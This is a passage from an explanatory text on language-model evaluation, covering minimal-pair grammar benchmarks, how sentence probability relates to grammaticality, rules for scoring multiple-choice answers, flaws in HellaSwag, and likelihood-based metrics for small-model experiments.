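Across all 12 categories, the LSTM scored 69.8%, GPT-2 81.5% and individual people 88.6%. The majority vote of 20 people matched the intended answer in 96.4% of the pairs checked. A model can therefore do better than the average person on a category and still make errors that a majority vote would avoid.

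Perplexity does not show these differences between categories. When Warstadt and colleagues retrained the LSTM on different amounts of Wikipedia text, its perplexity fell from 595 with 125,000 words to 53 with 64 million. Each doubling of the training text added about 6.2 points on pairs like the first in the table, but only 0.4 points on pairs like the last.

The whole-sentence score can also hide a model's preference for the wrong verb. Suppose that after "The cats" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.02 and "are" only 0.01. If "numerous" has a probability of 0.001 after "are" and 0.0001 after "is", the model still scores "The cats are numerous" five times as high as "The cats is numerous". Comparing only the probabilities of the verbs would expose the error. Warstadt and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar results on average, though not for every contrast.

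In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) object that the templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety of structure. Warstadt and colleagues accept that some sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but point out that both sentences in a pair are equally odd. This keeps the comparison within a pair fair, but does not show that a model would do as well on the more varied sentences people write.

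### Minimal pairs in 101 languages

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) uses real sentences rather than templates, taken from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in which linguists have marked the grammatical role of each word. A program finds a subject and its verb, then replaces the verb or participle with a form that has the wrong number, person or gender. This produced 128,321 pairs in 101 languages.

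The program also has to check that the altered sentence is wrong. In the Dutch texts, a plural subject before the verb took a plural verb 98.9% of the time. In Turkish it did so only 16.1% of the time, because Turkish speakers usually use the singular form with plural subjects too. A pair that treated the singular as an error would penalise a model for preferring a correct sentence. The program therefore dropped every type of agreement that held significantly less than 90% of the time.

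Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 large models. The best two, the base versions of Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, averaged 90.2%. The Llama model scored 99.0% on English, so the test is of little use for comparing good models in that language. The Goldfish models, which are small and each trained on a single language, averaged 93.8% on the 70 languages they cover, compared with 93.2% for Gemma.

Instruction tuning and other training after pretraining lowered accuracy by about 3.3 points, after adjusting for model size and family. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 85.8%. The chat version does not necessarily write less grammatically, because its later training was aimed at producing good answers rather than assigning accurate probabilities to sentences from newspapers and books.

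Models also made more mistakes when their tokeniser split the correct verb form into more pieces than the wrong one. Ranking accuracy therefore still depends on the tokeniser, though less than perplexity does.

Automatically generated pairs also contain errors. For *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) made 12,866 pairs in 33 languages with words like "ever" and "anymore", which usually need a negation or a question. Reviewers flagged a pair as lacking the intended contrast in 9.6% of their judgements overall and in 30% of those for English. These rates probably overstate how common the errors are, because two thirds of a typical review sample were pairs on which models had the strongest preferences, right or wrong. The team then corrected or removed the faulty pairs.

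A score well below chance is also informative. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) mentions Japanese pairs on which models scored as low as 17%, when guessing would give 50%. Those models usually preferred the unacceptable sentence, so they had learned some pattern that conflicts with the rule being tested.

### Probability and grammaticality

Linguists disagree about what such tests show. Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther argued in 2024 that people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative. They wrote that if a model's probabilities reflected grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

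Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, replied that there is no reason to expect a threshold. In their account, the probability of a sentence depends on how likely people are to express its message and on whether they make an error in doing so. With some simplifying assumptions, this gives:

log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message) + log P(error)

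If the two sentences express the same message, the message term cancels out and only the penalty for the error remains. When the messages differ, the message term also affects the ranking. For example, people write about one moon much more often than about several. Suppose the message about one moon has a log-probability of −20, the message about several has −26, and an error subtracts 4 nats. The ungrammatical "The moon emerge" then scores −24, above the grammatical "The moons emerge" at −26. GPT-2 does rank these two sentences that way. But "The moons emerges" would score −30, so "The moons emerge" still scores higher than the ungrammatical version of the same message.

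The researchers tested this account on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. As predicted, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together. The difference between them also correlated with the difference in how acceptable people found the sentences. The account also predicts that this second correlation weakens as the meanings of the two sentences diverge, which happened in English but not clearly in Chinese.

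GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B ranked about 80% of the English minimal pairs correctly. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, the area under the ROC curve was at most 0.75. This figure is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Pairing therefore improved ranking accuracy by only about five points over the best adjustment for length and word frequency. As both sides expected, no threshold would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well.

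Hu, Wilcox and colleagues' account may also explain why perplexity can miss differences in grammar. If a sentence's probability depends mostly on its message, a model can lower its perplexity a great deal by learning what people tend to write about, without getting better at grammar.

#### Do the decisive words decide?

A model can also rank a pair correctly for an unexpected reason. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, measured how much of the difference in perplexity came from the words that make one sentence right and the other wrong, such as "herself" and "himself". They put both sentences into one prompt that labelled one as grammatical and the other as ungrammatical, then swapped the sentences and recorded how each token's perplexity changed. They then calculated the share of the total change that came from the decisive words.

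The paper tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and concluded that the decisive words never fully explain the difference. On two BLiMP tasks, they accounted for at most about 50% of it. However, the paper also reports that they sometimes accounted for all of it on DUST, a set of ambiguous sentences.

The 50% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the measure averages the shares of the decisive words instead of adding them up. If "herself" and "himself" each account for half the change, together they account for all of it, but their average share is 50%. The measure also gave only about 60% in a control test with nonsense words, where one real word should have accounted for the whole change. Prins and colleagues also used a second measure that adds up the shares, and found that high accuracy did not go with a high share there either. Their general warning may therefore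 still be right, but the study does not establish how much the models rely on other words.

### Four ways to score an answer

Minimal pairs are easy to score because the sentences are similar, but the answers to a multiple-choice question often differ in length, so researchers must choose a rule for combining the probabilities of their tokens. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) treats even BLiMP as a multiple-choice test with two options, and compares the average log-probability per token instead of the total.

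Suppose answer A has two tokens with a total log-probability of −4 nats, and answer B has five tokens with a total of −6. A is 20 bytes long and B is 24. Without the question, after a general prompt such as "The answer is", their log-probabilities are −9 and −12. Four common rules give these scores:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −4 | −6 | A |
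| Average per token | −2.0 | −1.2 | B |
| Average per byte | −0.20 | −0.25 | A |
| Total minus the total without the question | 5 | 6 | B |

The model's probabilities are the same in every row. The total favours short answers, just as it favoured short sentences in SpanglishEval. The average per token favours answers that the tokeniser splits into many predictable pieces. The average per byte does not depend on the number of tokens, but it can still favour a long word that is easy to predict from its first few letters.

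Choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token is the same as choosing the one with the lowest perplexity. In *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this rule to test whether models could tell real research abstracts from copies with altered findings. The two best models picked the real abstract 88% to 92% of the time, compared with about 77% for 30 human experts. Perplexity can therefore be useful for ranking two texts with a single model, even where it is a poor way to compare different models on the same text.

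#### Synonyms that share the probability

The last rule in the table comes from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). A model has to divide its probability among all the ways of expressing an answer. If the listed answer is "computer", any probability the model gives to "PC" isn't counted, although "PC" would also be right. A wrong answer with no common synonyms can then score higher than the right one.

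Their correction measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer:

score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | general prompt)

In the example, the question makes A about 148 times as probable (e⁵) and B about 403 times (e⁶). This can help with synonyms. Suppose that "computer" gets a quarter of the concept's probability and "PC" gets the rest, both with and without the question. The quarter appears in both terms and cancels out, so the score is the same as if the model had only one word for the concept. If the question makes "PC" relatively more likely, for example through informal wording, the correction is only partial.

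Competition between synonyms does not always affect which answer a model chooses. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a test for this. If the total probability of all unlisted answers is smaller than the gap between the top two listed ones, synonyms cannot have changed the model's choice. Suppose the listed answers are "whirlpool bath", which is correct, and "puddle". If the model gives them 0.01 and 0.02, much of the remaining 0.97 could belong to "bathtub", and the model may have chosen wrongly only because of the wording. If it gives them 0.40 and 0.55, only 0.05 remains. Adding all of that to "whirlpool bath" would still leave it below "puddle", so synonyms cannot explain the mistake.

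Another way to avoid the problem is to list the answers in the prompt and compare only the probabilities of their letters, A to D. The letters are all the same length and have no synonyms. But a small base model may not have learned to answer by letter, and then it scores close to chance even on questions whose answers it could otherwise rank correctly.

### The probability of the wrong options

Under every scoring rule, a model's score still depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this dependence weakens the relationship between benchmark scores and training computation. They tested models from the Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360 families on benchmarks including HellaSwag and MMLU.

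An invented question with four options shows how a better model can lose a point:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| Correct answer's share of the listed total | 50% | 30% |
| Result | right | wrong |

The larger model gives the correct answer three times the probability that the smaller model does, so its loss on that answer is 1.1 nats lower. But it also gives the most likely wrong answer eight times the probability. To predict the larger model's test result from the smaller model, a researcher would need to forecast the probability of every answer, not just the correct one.

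This makes results on individual questions hard to predict, but many of these changes cancel out over thousands of questions, as differences between tasks do when scores are averaged across benchmarks.

### Answering without the question

Ranking accuracy, unlike perplexity, depends on how well the wrong answers are chosen. If they are badly written, off topic or different in style, a model can reject them without understanding the question. The traces left by SpanglishEval's generator are an example of this problem.

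HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, seems to be flawed. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) found typos, ungrammatical text and items with more than one equally good answer. When they removed the passages or replaced them with meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text, more than 65% of the models' choices stayed the same.

The 65% match means that the wording of the answers largely determines what the models choose. If the choices with and without the passage were unrelated and spread evenly over the four options, only about 25% would match. The 65% is not an accuracy, because matching choices can both be wrong. Subtracting each answer's log-probability without the passage, as Holtzman and colleagues do, would remove some of this preference for certain wordings. It would not fix an item with two good answers, so Chizhov and colleagues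 also published a filtered version of the test.

Even a carefully written multiple-choice question is easier than an open one, because a model can reach the right answer by elimination. Suppose model 1 can answer 60% of the questions without seeing the options, and can rule out two of the four options on the rest. If it guesses between the remaining two, its expected score is 60% + 20% = 80%. Model 2 can answer 64% without the options but picks at random on the others, so its expected score is 64% + 9% = 73%. Model 1 scores higher on the test, but model 2 would answer more of the same questions correctly if a user asked them without options.

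In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) propose removing the options from multiple-choice questions. The model writes its own answer, and a second language model checks whether it matches a reference answer. To test this, they had people grade answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two difficult knowledge tests. Answer matching agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, even when a fairly small model did the checking. Multiple-choice results agreed with the graders much less, and several models ranked differently under answer matching.

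Ranking can also underestimate a model. In Sennrich's translation tests, one system scored a sentence with the wrong verb form higher than the correct one, but produced a correct translation when it wrote its own. Testing free answers measures more directly what a user will get, but the model has to write a full answer to every question, the checker can make mistakes, and each question needs a clear reference answer. It is also unsuitable for small base models that rarely write a usable answer.

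### Likelihood in small experiments

There is good evidence for returning to probabilities when testing small models. Developers often train small models on several collections of text to decide which one to use for a large model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 collections. The results of the 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two collections was better for the largest models in about 80% of pairs.

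Continuous scores based on the likelihood of the answers gave better predictions than accuracy did, with less computation. On MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, these scores predicted more than 80% of the comparisons correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, with only 0.01% of the computation needed for the largest models.

This result is compatible with the finding that models with the same loss can have different abilities when their training data differ. That finding concerns loss on ordinary text, whereas *DataDecide* measured the likelihood of answers to the test questions. *DataDecide* also used likelihood only to predict the accuracy of the largest models, which remained the measure of success.

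*Signal and Noise*, by Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), explains part of the advantage. A benchmark's signal is how widely it separates better models from worse ones, and its noise is how much a model's score varies between training steps. The researchers compared 30 benchmarks using 375 models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. Benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise were more reliable for decisions based on small models, and switching from accuracy to a measure based on perplexity often improved the ratio.

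Loss on the correct answers can reveal a difference between models that accuracy misses. Suppose two small models score 25% and 26% on 1,000 questions with four options each. The standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, so the scores don't show that one model is better than the other, or that either is better than guessing. Suppose also that the second model's loss on the correct answers is 0.1 nats lower on average, and that this difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across questions. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.016 nats, so the difference is more than six times its standard error.

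For models that score near chance, the likelihood of the correct answer is usually a better measure than accuracy. Accuracy becomes more useful as models improve and the differences between them grow. If two models score around 70% on 1,000 questions, a gap of more than about 4 points between them is unlikely to be due to chance. With 10,000 questions, a gap of 1.3 points is enough. These thresholds are for independent scores, and they are smaller if the models tend to miss the same questions.

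Even a clear difference in accuracy is useful only if the test resembles the task. It is good evidence for choosing a model for a speech recogniser that picks among similar candidates, as long as the test's wrong options are realistic. A developer whose users will ask open questions should give more weight to free-form answers, even if the multiple-choice gap is well above 4 points.
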